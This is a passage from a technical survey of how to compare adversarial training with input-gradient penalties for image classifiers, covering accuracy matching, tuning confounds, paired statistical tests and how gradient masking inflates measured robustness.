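For a budget of ε = 0.1, this coefficient is about 0.80 when q is 0.1, 0.083 when q is 1, and 0.010 when q is 10. Even though the attacker's budget is fixed, weight decay therefore weakens during training if the model's errors shrink relative to its weights. A ridge regression with a constant coefficient would follow a different path.

Copying both schedules does not make the match exact, because the random part of the updates still differs slightly. Sabelli bounds the resulting gap in the error and in the squared length of the weights by a constant times ε²(½ − 1/π), over a fixed period of training in which both quantities stay within positive limits. The learning rate also needs separate care, because ordinary least squares without label noise has a range of constant rates that bring the weights steadily closer to the optimum, but no constant rate guarantees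 this for the adversarial version.

If q converges during training, the final weights are those of a ridge regression whose coefficient is the limiting value of λ_eff. So in this simple model, some penalty weight reproduces the end result of adversarial training. But finding that weight in advance requires solving an equation that involves ε, the covariance of the data, the true weights and the learning rate.

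## Matching the trained networks by accuracy

Outcome matching avoids converting ε to λ. The experimenter trains networks with each method at many strengths, measures the results, and then chooses which networks to compare, usually those with equal clean accuracy. On a graph of robust accuracy against clean accuracy, each network is a point, and the points for one method form its trade-off curve. The vertical distance between two curves at a given clean accuracy is the difference in robust accuracy between the methods.

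### Interpolating between networks

Two methods rarely produce networks with exactly the same clean accuracy, so the experimenter has to interpolate. Suppose two networks of one method have clean accuracies c₁ and c₂ and robust accuracies r₁ and r₂. At a clean accuracy c between them, a straight line gives

r(c) = r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)(c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁)

Finlay and Oberman's penalty network with λ = 1 has a clean accuracy of 91.0%, while their two adversarially trained networks have 93.8% and 83.7%. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained networks have robust accuracies of 46.1% and 54.0%. Interpolating linearly between them at a clean accuracy of 91.0% gives 46.1 + 7.9 × 2.8/10.1 ≈ 48.3%. The penalty network's robust accuracy is 41.3%, seven points lower.

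A user could obtain the interpolated value by picking one of the two adversarial networks at random for each image, with a 72% chance of picking the one trained at 2/255. An attacker who can't predict the choice has to use the same change against both networks, and so does no better on average than by attacking each separately. A single network trained at a budget between 2/255 and 8/255 would probably be more robust than this random mixture. The experimenter needs such a network anyway to compare activations, because an interpolated point has no activations.

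At a test budget of 2/255, the same calculation gives 81.5% for adversarial training, exactly the penalty network's score. This tie is misleading because the network trained at 2/255 has a robust accuracy of 83.2% at this budget and a higher clean accuracy than the penalty network, so nobody would choose the interpolated mixture over it. It is better to compare the highest robust accuracy each method reaches at or above a given clean accuracy. By this measure, adversarial training leads by 1.7 points.

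Adversarial training can also have more than one strength setting. *Generalist++* (2025) has a separate factor for the share of the loss from attacked images. Varying this share at a fixed budget produces a different curve from varying the budget. The experimenter can plot all the networks together and keep only the Pareto frontier, the networks that no other network of the same method beats on both accuracies. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) does this for a language model. It varies a regularisation weight and the number of attack steps, then compares methods at similar rates of compliance with harmless requests.

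### What to hold equal

Matching networks on clean accuracy shows how much robustness each method provides for a given loss of clean accuracy. If the networks are matched on robust accuracy instead, the comparison shows how much clean accuracy each method loses to reach a required level of robustness. When the curves of robust accuracy against clean accuracy both slope downwards and one lies above the other throughout, the two comparisons favour the same method, but one can be much more precise than the other.

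Where a curve is steep, a small error in matching clean accuracy has a large effect on robust accuracy. Between Finlay and Oberman's ordinary network and the one trained at 2/255, clean accuracy falls by 1.8 points while robust accuracy at 8/255 rises by 45. At that rate, a mismatch of 0.3 points in clean accuracy could shift robust accuracy by 7.5 points. Where the curve is flat, matching on robust accuracy is unreliable, because networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can differ widely in clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports such a case for ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training. Raising the training budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, from 82.1% to 77.6%, but raised robust accuracy only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The paper also averages the two accuracies into a single score, which makes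 matching unnecessary but assumes that a point of clean accuracy is worth as much as a point of robust accuracy.

Matching networks on their average input-gradient norm tests whether adversarial training does anything besides reduce the slope of the loss. If two networks have equal gradient norms but different robustness, the slope at the images can't be the whole explanation. The experimenter should measure the norms on test images, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the norms fell on training images during training but rose on test images. In experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, they also found that the gradients at the images were on average half as large as those in the surrounding region.

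A measure that covers the surrounding region doesn't solve the problem either, as the results of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, illustrate. For each image x, they searched within the budget for the point x′ that maximised

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f gives the class scores, and averaged the result over the images. This average is the empirical local Lipschitz constant, and a lower value means a smoother network. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack.

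| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 43.7% | 28.0 |

The gradient-penalty and TRADES networks are almost equally smooth, but the TRADES network is twice as robust. One possible reason is that smoothness protects a network only in proportion to its margins, the differences between the correct class's score and the others. Yang and colleagues prove that a prediction is safe within a distance r if the margin is at least 2 and no score changes faster than 1/r. A network with margins half as large would need to be twice as smooth for the same protection. *RobustBench*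 (2020), a public collection of robust networks, shows a clear relationship between smoothness and robust accuracy, but among networks already trained for robustness, so it is weak support for treating equal smoothness as equal strength across penalties and adversarial training.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a similar comparison for photographs collected in a new way, without any attack. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that ordinary accuracy almost completely predicted accuracy on some of the new test sets. A defence that merely raised both accuracies along this line had added no robustness of its own. They therefore defined effective robustness as

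ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A network's accuracy is acc₁ on the standard test set and acc₂ on the new one. The function β gives the expected acc₂ for a given acc₁, based on a line fitted to 78 networks without any robustness training. Before the fit, each accuracy p was replaced with log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Ordinary networks make a poor baseline for adversarial attacks at 8/255 because nearly all of them have close to zero accuracy. The trade-off curve of adversarial training can serve as the baseline instead, and against it Finlay and Oberman's network with λ = 1 has an effective robustness of −7 points. But positive effective robustness doesn't always mean a method is useful, since the method may lower both accuracies and still be above the baseline. Taori and colleagues saw this in adversarially trained networks tested on a set of similar video frames.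 The networks' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, yet for one common network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that, for natural changes in the data, training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. An ordinary network trained on fewer images could serve as a similar control here. It could match a robust network's clean accuracy, which would help separate the effects of lower accuracy from those of robustness training.

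### The experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared whole curves for gradient penalties and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All their networks had six convolutional layers, each with 64 output channels and followed by batch normalisation and ReLU units, and then a final linear layer. The convolutions moved one pixel at a time in the first layer and two in the others, so the image shrank as it passed through the network. For each training method they trained networks at a range of strengths:

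- penalties on the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient;
- training on clean images together with one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks;
- training with seven-step PGD from random starting points, with steps of a fifth of the budget;
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

They also tried one-step training in which the weight updates accounted for how the attack depends on the weights. This took longer and made no significant difference.

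They attacked every network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range and recorded its vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class the attack changed. Vulnerability also counts changes from one wrong class to another, so a network with 80% clean accuracy and 30% vulnerability could have a robust accuracy anywhere from 50% to 70%. In separate experiments on enlarged images, however, vulnerability was almost exactly proportional to the loss of accuracy under attack. Vulnerability and robust accuracy should therefore rank networks of equal clean accuracy in much the same way.

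The curves for the gradient penalties, one-step training and PGD training nearly coincided. At high strengths, all of them had much better trade-offs than the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which doesn't take into account the network's predicted class probabilities. The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 made little difference. Networks trained at corresponding nominal strengths also had similar accuracies and gradient norms, as Proposition 3 predicts.

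To check that the result didn't depend on the attack, the experimenters repeated the comparison with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the curves looked essentially the same. They also tried single-step and iterative attacks in both norms on ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty. The measured vulnerabilities differed considerably between attacks but rose with the gradient norm in much the same way.

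This is good evidence that the methods are interchangeable for small attacks on small networks. It is much weaker evidence for attacks of size 8/255, where curvature matters more, and for larger networks, whose loss may more easily rise steeply just beyond the training images. All the attacks used gradients, so if a penalty had caused gradient masking, changing from PGD to DeepFool might not have revealed it. The experiment predates AutoAttack, now a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

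### Curves at larger strengths

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, plotted similar curves on CIFAR-10 for a larger network, an 11-layer VGG. They trained every network for 300 epochs and attacked it with forty steps of PGD at several test budgets. The methods included PGD training, a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, and penalties on the class scores.

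At small strengths, the loss-gradient penalty did better than PGD training, keeping a higher clean accuracy while improving robustness to small attacks. At large strengths, PGD training did better, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to the failure of the first-order approximation. A researcher who trains one network per method could therefore find either method better, depending on the strengths chosen. Penalties in different norms behaved similarly, as in the experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

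The networks also differed in a way that the accuracies don't show. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and the product of these norms over all layers limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere. Stronger PGD training made the network more stable near the images but increased this product. Stronger penalties on the class scores also made the network more stable near the images, but they reduced the product. PGD training thus seems to make the network stable near the data without making it smooth everywhere. Because the product moves in opposite directions as the two methods get stronger, it can't be used to match them.

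### The objection to selecting on an outcome

A serious objection to matching on clean accuracy is that clean accuracy depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and chance, as well as on the strength of the method. Two networks can have the same clean accuracy even though one lost accuracy as it gained robustness and the other was trained badly. Bad training often lowers clean accuracy without adding any robustness. Matching can therefore pair a well-tuned network of one method with a badly tuned network of the other, and the gap in robustness between them then partly measures the tuning.

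Suppose an adversarially trained network has 88% clean accuracy and 48% robust accuracy. A penalty network trained with too high a learning rate has 88% and 30%, so the two match exactly on clean accuracy and differ by 18 points on robust accuracy. With a better learning rate and a stronger penalty, the same method might have reached 88% and 44%, reducing the gap to four points.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. Their gradient-penalty and adversarially trained networks differ by less than three points in clean accuracy, but the penalty network's robust accuracy is 22 points lower. They used Finlay and Oberman's published code for the penalty, yet Finlay and Oberman had reached 91.0% clean and 41.3% robust accuracy at almost the same budget and under more attacks. The two experiments used different networks and different gradient norms, so tuning may not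 explain all of the difference. Still, Yang and colleagues write that they weren't aiming for the best performance of any method, and they trained each network only once. Their penalty network also reached only 94.9% clean accuracy on its training images, compared with 99.8% for the adversarially trained network.

The usual reply is that experimenters should report whole curves and tune both methods equally. A badly tuned network then drops off the frontier and does no harm, but only if the search finds a network trained with the same method that beats it on both accuracies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presumably wanted their curvature penalty to do well, yet the version that Qin and colleagues retrained was nearly eight points more robust than theirs.

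Equal tuning is also hard to define. For their experiments on small training sets, Bietti and colleagues tried eight strengths of the loss-gradient penalty and six of ℓ2 PGD training, each with four learning rates, for a total of 32 settings against 24. Those totals are close, but LLR has two penalty weights, and trying five values of each takes 25 settings at each learning rate. An experimenter therefore can't always give two methods the same number of runs and also search their grids equally finely.

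With more runs, the best result also tends to improve by luck alone. If identical settings give results with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.5 points above the mean, and the best of thirty about 0.6. The experimenter should therefore select networks on validation images and report their accuracy on test images not used in the selection. Plotting the gap between the methods after 10, 20 and 40 runs each would also help. If the gap is still shrinking at 40, the tuning isn't finished.

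The objection therefore rules out relying on a single matched pair, but not on two carefully tuned curves. These curves show only what each method has achieved with the tuning so far, and the data alone don't determine where they lie. Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. They prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists, although no known training method finds it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the trade-off as inherent in adversarial training but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because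 the class of models is too simple. If he is right, a larger network could move both curves, possibly by different amounts.

Matching on robust accuracy or gradient norm doesn't escape the objection, because those are results of training too.

### Training controls

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty forms of adversarial training in one codebase, most of them designed to need less computation than PGD training. They used one network design per dataset, the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and no extra training data. Their CIFAR-10 results include PGD training with and without weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights during training.

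| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, no weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% |

GAT uses less compute than PGD training and adds a regulariser. At nearly equal clean accuracy, its robust accuracy is almost five points higher than that of the PGD network trained without weight averaging. This isn't a fair match, because the benchmark used weight averaging for GAT. Weight averaging alone changed the PGD network's clean accuracy by three points and its robust accuracy by six, which is more than many published differences between methods.

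Data augmentation can change which method is more accurate. When Bietti and colleagues trained the VGG network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with randomly shifted and mirrored copies, the loss-gradient penalty reached a clean accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 51.3% for ℓ2 PGD training. Without these copies, PGD training was slightly ahead, at 44.4% against 43.9%. With a ResNet-18, the penalty was ahead in both cases. A comparison on one architecture and one augmentation scheme may therefore not hold for others.

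Both methods should also use the same initial weights, the same order of training images and the same optimizer. The best learning rate may differ between them, so the experimenter should search the same range for both.

The stopping rule matters because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy gets worse on test images late in training while still improving on training images. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images, a gap of 50 points, compared with only four points for the penalty network. Stopping both after a fixed number of epochs could therefore hurt adversarial training much more. Yang and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping was the only one of several remedies that helped to some extent.

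The measure used to decide when to stop training also matters. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that with weak or no PGD training, the test loss began to rise after about 50 epochs, although the clean error kept falling. Stopping at the lowest clean error would therefore select a later and more vulnerable network than stopping at the lowest test loss. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of each network with the highest robust accuracy on them under ten steps of PGD. This rule is sensible as long as the attack works equally well against networks trained with either method.

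As with Finlay and Oberman's penalty, training for equal epochs takes unequal computing time. In the benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds on CIFAR-10, and GAT took 2,876. Equal epochs are the more natural choice for studying what a method does to a network. But if the aim is to choose a method for a fixed amount of computing time, the faster one should be allowed to use the time it saves for longer training or more tuning.

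### Sampling error and paired tests

A measured accuracy p on n test images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/n )

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 5,000 images, the standard error is √(0.25/5,000) ≈ 0.0071, or about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either way. For the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of 5,000 images, the standard error is √2 times as large, or 1.0 point. Finlay and Oberman attacked only 1,000 images, where it would be about 2.2 points. Their seven-point gap at equal clean accuracy is about three times that, but a two-point gap would have been weak evidence of a difference.

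Testing both networks on the same images gives a sharper comparison, because some images are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which network is better. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. Let b be the share that only network A classifies correctly under attack, and c the share that only network B does. The difference in robust accuracy is b − c, with a standard error of

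√( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

Suppose A has a robust accuracy of 51% and B 49% on the same 5,000 images. If A alone is right on 300 images and B alone on 200, then b = 0.06 and c = 0.04, and the standard error is about 0.45 points. The two-point difference is about 4.5 standard errors, compared with two if the networks had been tested on separate sets of 5,000 images. McNemar's test uses the same idea and compares the two counts, 300 and 200, directly. The experimenter has to save the result for each image, because the overall accuracies aren't enough to calculate b and c.

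A paired test on images applies only to these two networks. To draw a conclusion about the methods, the experimenter has to train several networks with each method and vary the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images. Bietti and colleagues took a similar approach with small training sets. They drew ten random subsets of CIFAR-10, trained each method on all ten, and compared the methods with t-tests paired by subset.

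Pan and Yao trained every network with three seeds. For most methods, the standard deviation of robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below one point, and for PGD training with weight averaging it was 0.15. ELLE, which adds a penalty on local nonlinearity to single-step adversarial training, varied far more. Its mean was 32.5% and its standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures. With only one run, ELLE could have appeared close to the best methods or close to an undefended network.

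## How an input-gradient penalty can mislead attacks

Testing on the same images and repeating the training with several seeds reduces the noise in a comparison, but not the bias from adversarial examples that the attack misses. Because of these misses, every measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and two such estimates are comparable only if the attack misses about equally often on both networks. This condition may not hold when one network is trained with a gradient penalty, because PGD uses the input gradient to find adversarial examples and the penalty changes that gradient directly.

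Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, applies the term gradient masking to any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attacks, for example because it is tiny, noisy or points in the wrong direction. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, add that a defence can do this unintentionally. The definition can be made exact for a single image that the network classifies correctly, given an attack budget ε. If no change within the budget alters the predicted class, the network is robust at that image. If such a change exists but a gradient-based attack doesn't find it, the gradients are masked at that image for that attack. The attack fails in both cases, so the image counts towards the measured robust accuracy either way.

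A small input gradient is compatible with either case. Finlay and Oberman give a condition that guarantees robustness. Let L₀ be a loss below which the prediction is always correct. For cross-entropy this is log 2 ≈ 0.693, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. The image is safe if

L(x) + ε‖g‖_q + ω(ε) < L₀

where ω(ε), like the local-linearity error γ, covers the rise that the first-order value misses. The penalty puts no limit on ω, so a network can satisfy it and stay vulnerable, either by saturating the loss or by flattening it only at the training images.

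### Saturation

The class scores of a network are also called logits. Written in terms of the logits' gradients, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓzₖ

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, so g is tiny.

The linear classifier from the earlier example had a margin of 2 and weights with ‖w‖₁ = 30. Multiplying its weights and bias by 10 has the following effects.

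| | Original | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 20 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| Gradient norm ‖g‖₁ | 3.58 | 0.0000006 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Scaling reduces the gradient norm at the image by a factor of 5.8 million, but every input keeps its predicted class, so every adversarial example still works. The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is 2/30 before scaling and 20/300 after, or about 17/255 in both cases. The loss at the boundary is 0.693 for both classifiers. Because scaling lowers the loss at the image, the average slope an attacker would meet on the way to the boundary rises from 8.5 to 10.4.

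Training can favour scaling up the weights because this lowers both the ordinary loss and the gradient penalty, but only if the network already classifies nearly all training images correctly. For a misclassified image with a margin of −2, multiplying the margin by 10 raises the loss from 2.1 to 20 and the gradient norm from 26 to 300. The gradient-penalty network of Yang and colleagues still misclassified about 5% of its training images, which would have limited this effect.

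In exact arithmetic, the scaled classifier is no harder to attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient. In single precision, however, a probability of 1 − 0.000000002 rounds to exactly 1, so a program that subtracts the label from it gets zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Goodfellow mentions this kind of numerical saturation as a cause of failed evaluations. Attacking the margin would avoid the problem, since multiplying the weights by 10 makes the margin's gradient ten times larger.

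The gradient also shrinks if the network's confidence becomes very low. Dividing the same weights and bias by 100 lowers the gradient norm from 3.58 to 0.15, but the loss rises to 0.683, only 0.01 below its value at the boundary. The gradient and the gap between the loss and its boundary value shrink together, so the network is no more robust. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why one form of defensive distillation, an early defence that rescales the logits, is weak.

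### Flatness only at the training images

Goodfellow's staircase function is an extreme example of a loss that is flat where anyone measures it. The function rounds each pixel value x up to one of 255 levels:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉/255

Putting h in front of any vulnerable network doesn't change its predictions on images stored with 8 bits per value, because those images already lie on these levels. The derivative of h is zero almost everywhere, so a program that differentiates through it returns a zero gradient, and an input-gradient penalty would be zero whatever its weight. But any adversarial example stored in 8 bits still fools the network. Goodfellow also gives a continuous version, which replaces the jumps with steep ramps so narrow that random samples rarely land on them.

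Training with the penalty could produce a flat spot around each training image, much like a step of a staircase, even though the network has no staircase built in. Suppose that along one direction the loss is 0.1 up to a distance of 1/255 and then rises with a slope of 50. At 8/255 it reaches 0.1 + 50 × 7/255 ≈ 1.47, well past 0.693. The gradient at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero and FGSM doesn't move. PGD with a random start would probably begin on the slope and succeed. With thousands of pixels, though, the region around the flat spot may contain many separate peaks, and an attack can get stuck on a low one.

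Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty also depends on the loss a step away from the image, but their step was very short, with a Euclidean length of h = 0.01. For their ℓ1 penalty, the step is spread evenly over all pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, each value changes by 0.01/55.4, or about 0.05/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by about 170 times as much.

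### How masking creates false parity

Let a be a network's clean accuracy and r its true robust accuracy, so that a share a − r of the images is correctly classified but vulnerable. If an attack misses a fraction q of these vulnerable images, the measured robust accuracy is

r + q(a − r)

Suppose an adversarially trained network and a penalty network both have 85% clean accuracy, and their true robust accuracies are 48% and 36%. A weak attack misses 8% of the vulnerable images for the adversarially trained network, which adds 3 points to its measured robust accuracy, and 31% for the penalty network, which adds 15. Both networks then appear to have 51% robust accuracy, which hides the real gap of 12 points. If a better attack adds only 1 point and 5 points, the measured accuracies are 49% and 41%, which reveals 8 of the 12 points.

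Outcome matching doesn't correct this error. An experimenter who matched these networks on measured robust accuracy would consider them equally robust, and might then attribute differences between their representations to the training method.

### Evidence that gradient penalties need not mask

Finlay and Oberman claim that their penalty is competitive with adversarial training and causes no masking. They tested it with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Boundary attack and the LogBarrier attack. Carlini–Wagner optimises a loss based on the decision boundary, the Boundary attack uses no gradients, and LogBarrier also searches beyond the image's immediate neighbourhood. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks found a closer one for a significant share. They base the claim of near parity on the gap of about five points at 8/255, which grows to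 seven at equal clean accuracy.

They also estimated ω directly and found that their penalty had reduced it about as much as adversarial training had. For ℓ2 changes of length 0.5, ω was 1.80 in the ordinary network and 0.02 both with an ℓ2 penalty of λ = 1 and with adversarial training at 8/255. But they estimated it by random sampling with the statistical method behind CLEVER, the robustness score that Goodfellow's staircase defeats. Their results show that the estimates can be too low. For the network with an ℓ1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the condition above implied an error rate of at most 19.4% at 2/255, yet attacks raised it to 24.9%. For λ = 1 at 8/255, the implied limit was 55.3% and attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%. The adversarially trained networks exceeded their implied limit only once, by less than a percentage point.

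A certificate gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on gradients. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The size of the majority determines an ℓ2 distance within which that answer is guaranteed not to change. The network with an ℓ2 penalty of λ = 1 had a certified accuracy of 37% at a distance of 0.5, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2.3/255. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, but this result makes it unlikely that the penalty's robustness at small budgets is only gradient masking. At a distance of 1.0 the certified accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, so the certificate gives no evidence of robustness at 8/255.

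Two other experiments found little masking from first-order penalties. In one, Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a Jacobian penalty. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 18.5% under FGSM, 13.0% under PGD and 10.0% under AutoAttack. The 8.5-point drop from FGSM to AutoAttack is close to the 7.5-point drop for a PGD-trained network, from 35.0% to 27.5%. So the penalty network was less robust, but its gradients were not noticeably more misleading.

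*SOAR* (2020) tests the nominal match λ = ε = 8/255 on a small residual network. With the penalty ε‖g‖₁ computed at the clean images, the network reached 74.4% clean accuracy and 23.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training did better on both, with 80.6% and 42.9%. The penalty network had 68.6% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from another network, so PGD on its own gradients was a much stronger attack, as expected without gradient masking.

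### SOAR, before and after stronger attacks

*SOAR* is named for its second-order penalty, which bounds the rise in the loss using the gradient and the curvature. The penalty estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. The paper derives why this can still fail. For a linear classifier that predicts a probability p, with label y equal to 0 or 1, the gradient is (p − y)w and the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Both approach zero as the prediction becomes confident and correct. In the example above, multiplying the weights by 10 makes the curvature along the attack about 500,000 times smaller.

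This seems to have happened when the experimenters computed the penalty at the clean images. The network's average confidence on test images was 99.99%, compared with 70.3% for adversarial training, and on average only 1,043 of the 3,072 gradient components were nonzero. Accuracy was 91.7% on clean images and 89.2% under PGD, but only 2.9% on attacked images made for a separate, ordinary network. Those images lie within the same budget of 8/255, so the true robust accuracy can't be above 2.9%.

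To avoid saturation, the published version computes the penalty after one attack step has moved the input to a point where the network is less confident. This makes the method partly adversarial training. The next table compares it with adversarial training and with the first-order penalty computed at the same kind of point, all at 8/255. The SimBA attack uses only the network's output scores. The last attack in the table is the targeted part of AutoAttack that uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy.

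| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | SimBA | Targeted logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.6% | 42.9% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| First-order penalty | 65.8% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 27.6% |
| SOAR | 88.0% | 56.1% | 68.6% | 18.3% |

SOAR was 13 points ahead of adversarial training under PGD but 21 points behind under the targeted attack. PGD missed at least 54% of SOAR's vulnerable images, compared with at least 9% for adversarial training and 12% for the first-order penalty. The reversal was larger for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1.74. SOAR scored 56.9% against 100-step PGD, compared with 28.1% for adversarial training. Against the targeted attack, SOAR fell to 1.0%, compared with 22.0% for adversarial training.

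The paper suggests that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, may still mask gradients to some extent, or may rely on an approximation that is poor at large budgets. It argues that masking can't explain all the robustness, because gradient-free attacks didn't reduce accuracy to zero. That argument is weak on its own, since those attacks also give only upper estimates of robust accuracy. Some of the robustness seems real at smaller budgets, because SOAR kept 52.6% accuracy under the targeted attack at 4/255, compared with 60.1% for adversarial training. The network's average confidence was still 97.7%, so saturation may well have remained part of the problem.

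### Logit pairing

Penalties on the logits can also mask gradients. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training networks to give pairs of images similar logits. It reported that clean logit pairing, in which both images are unaltered, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. A related penalty, logit squeezing, keeps the logits small. Neither clean logit pairing nor logit squeezing needs attacked images during training.

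In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained such networks and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD. They first used default settings and one starting point. They then searched for better step sizes and used more steps, with 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

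| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing went from 11 points ahead of adversarial training to 5 points behind. On MNIST, the default attack missed about 70% of the vulnerable images for logit squeezing and 66% for adversarial training. But 94% of all images were vulnerable with logit squeezing and only 11% with adversarial training, so the missed images added 66 points to logit squeezing's measured accuracy and 7 to adversarial training's. A weak attack therefore favours the less robust network, even when it misses a similar share of vulnerable images in both.

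Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima. For some images, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

Adversarial logit pairing, which pairs each image with an attacked copy, had more mixed results. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye later reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.6%. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues observed that the loss surface was bumpier than that of ordinary networks and had small gradients near the starting point. On CIFAR-10, however, a network with adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack of Mosbach and colleagues, slightly more than any of their networks with adversarial training alone. Mosbach and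 colleagues couldn't tell whether the advantage was real robustness or remaining distortion of the loss surface.

### Masking in adversarial training

Adversarial training can also mask gradients, particularly if it uses a one-step attack. FGSM training minimises the loss at x + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. Because g depends on the weights, the network can lower this loss either by classifying the worst nearby images correctly or by changing g so that the step does little to raise the loss.

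Gomes got both outcomes from the same training recipe. One network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had 33.5% robust accuracy under FGSM and 26.0% under AutoAttack, much like a PGD-trained network. Another had 73.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, a sudden failure known as catastrophic overfitting. A network trained at 16/255 classified 77.0% of images correctly under FGSM at 8/255, more than the 71.0% it classified correctly without an attack. Its accuracy under PGD was again zero.

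Label smoothing can also hide such a failure from PGD. It lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 1 − δ and divides δ among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined it with one-step training from a large random starting change. As they raised δ, the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under twenty steps of PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. They then developed an attack guided by a second network whose gradients are not masked. For a wide network with δ = 0.75, this attack reduced robust accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 41.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

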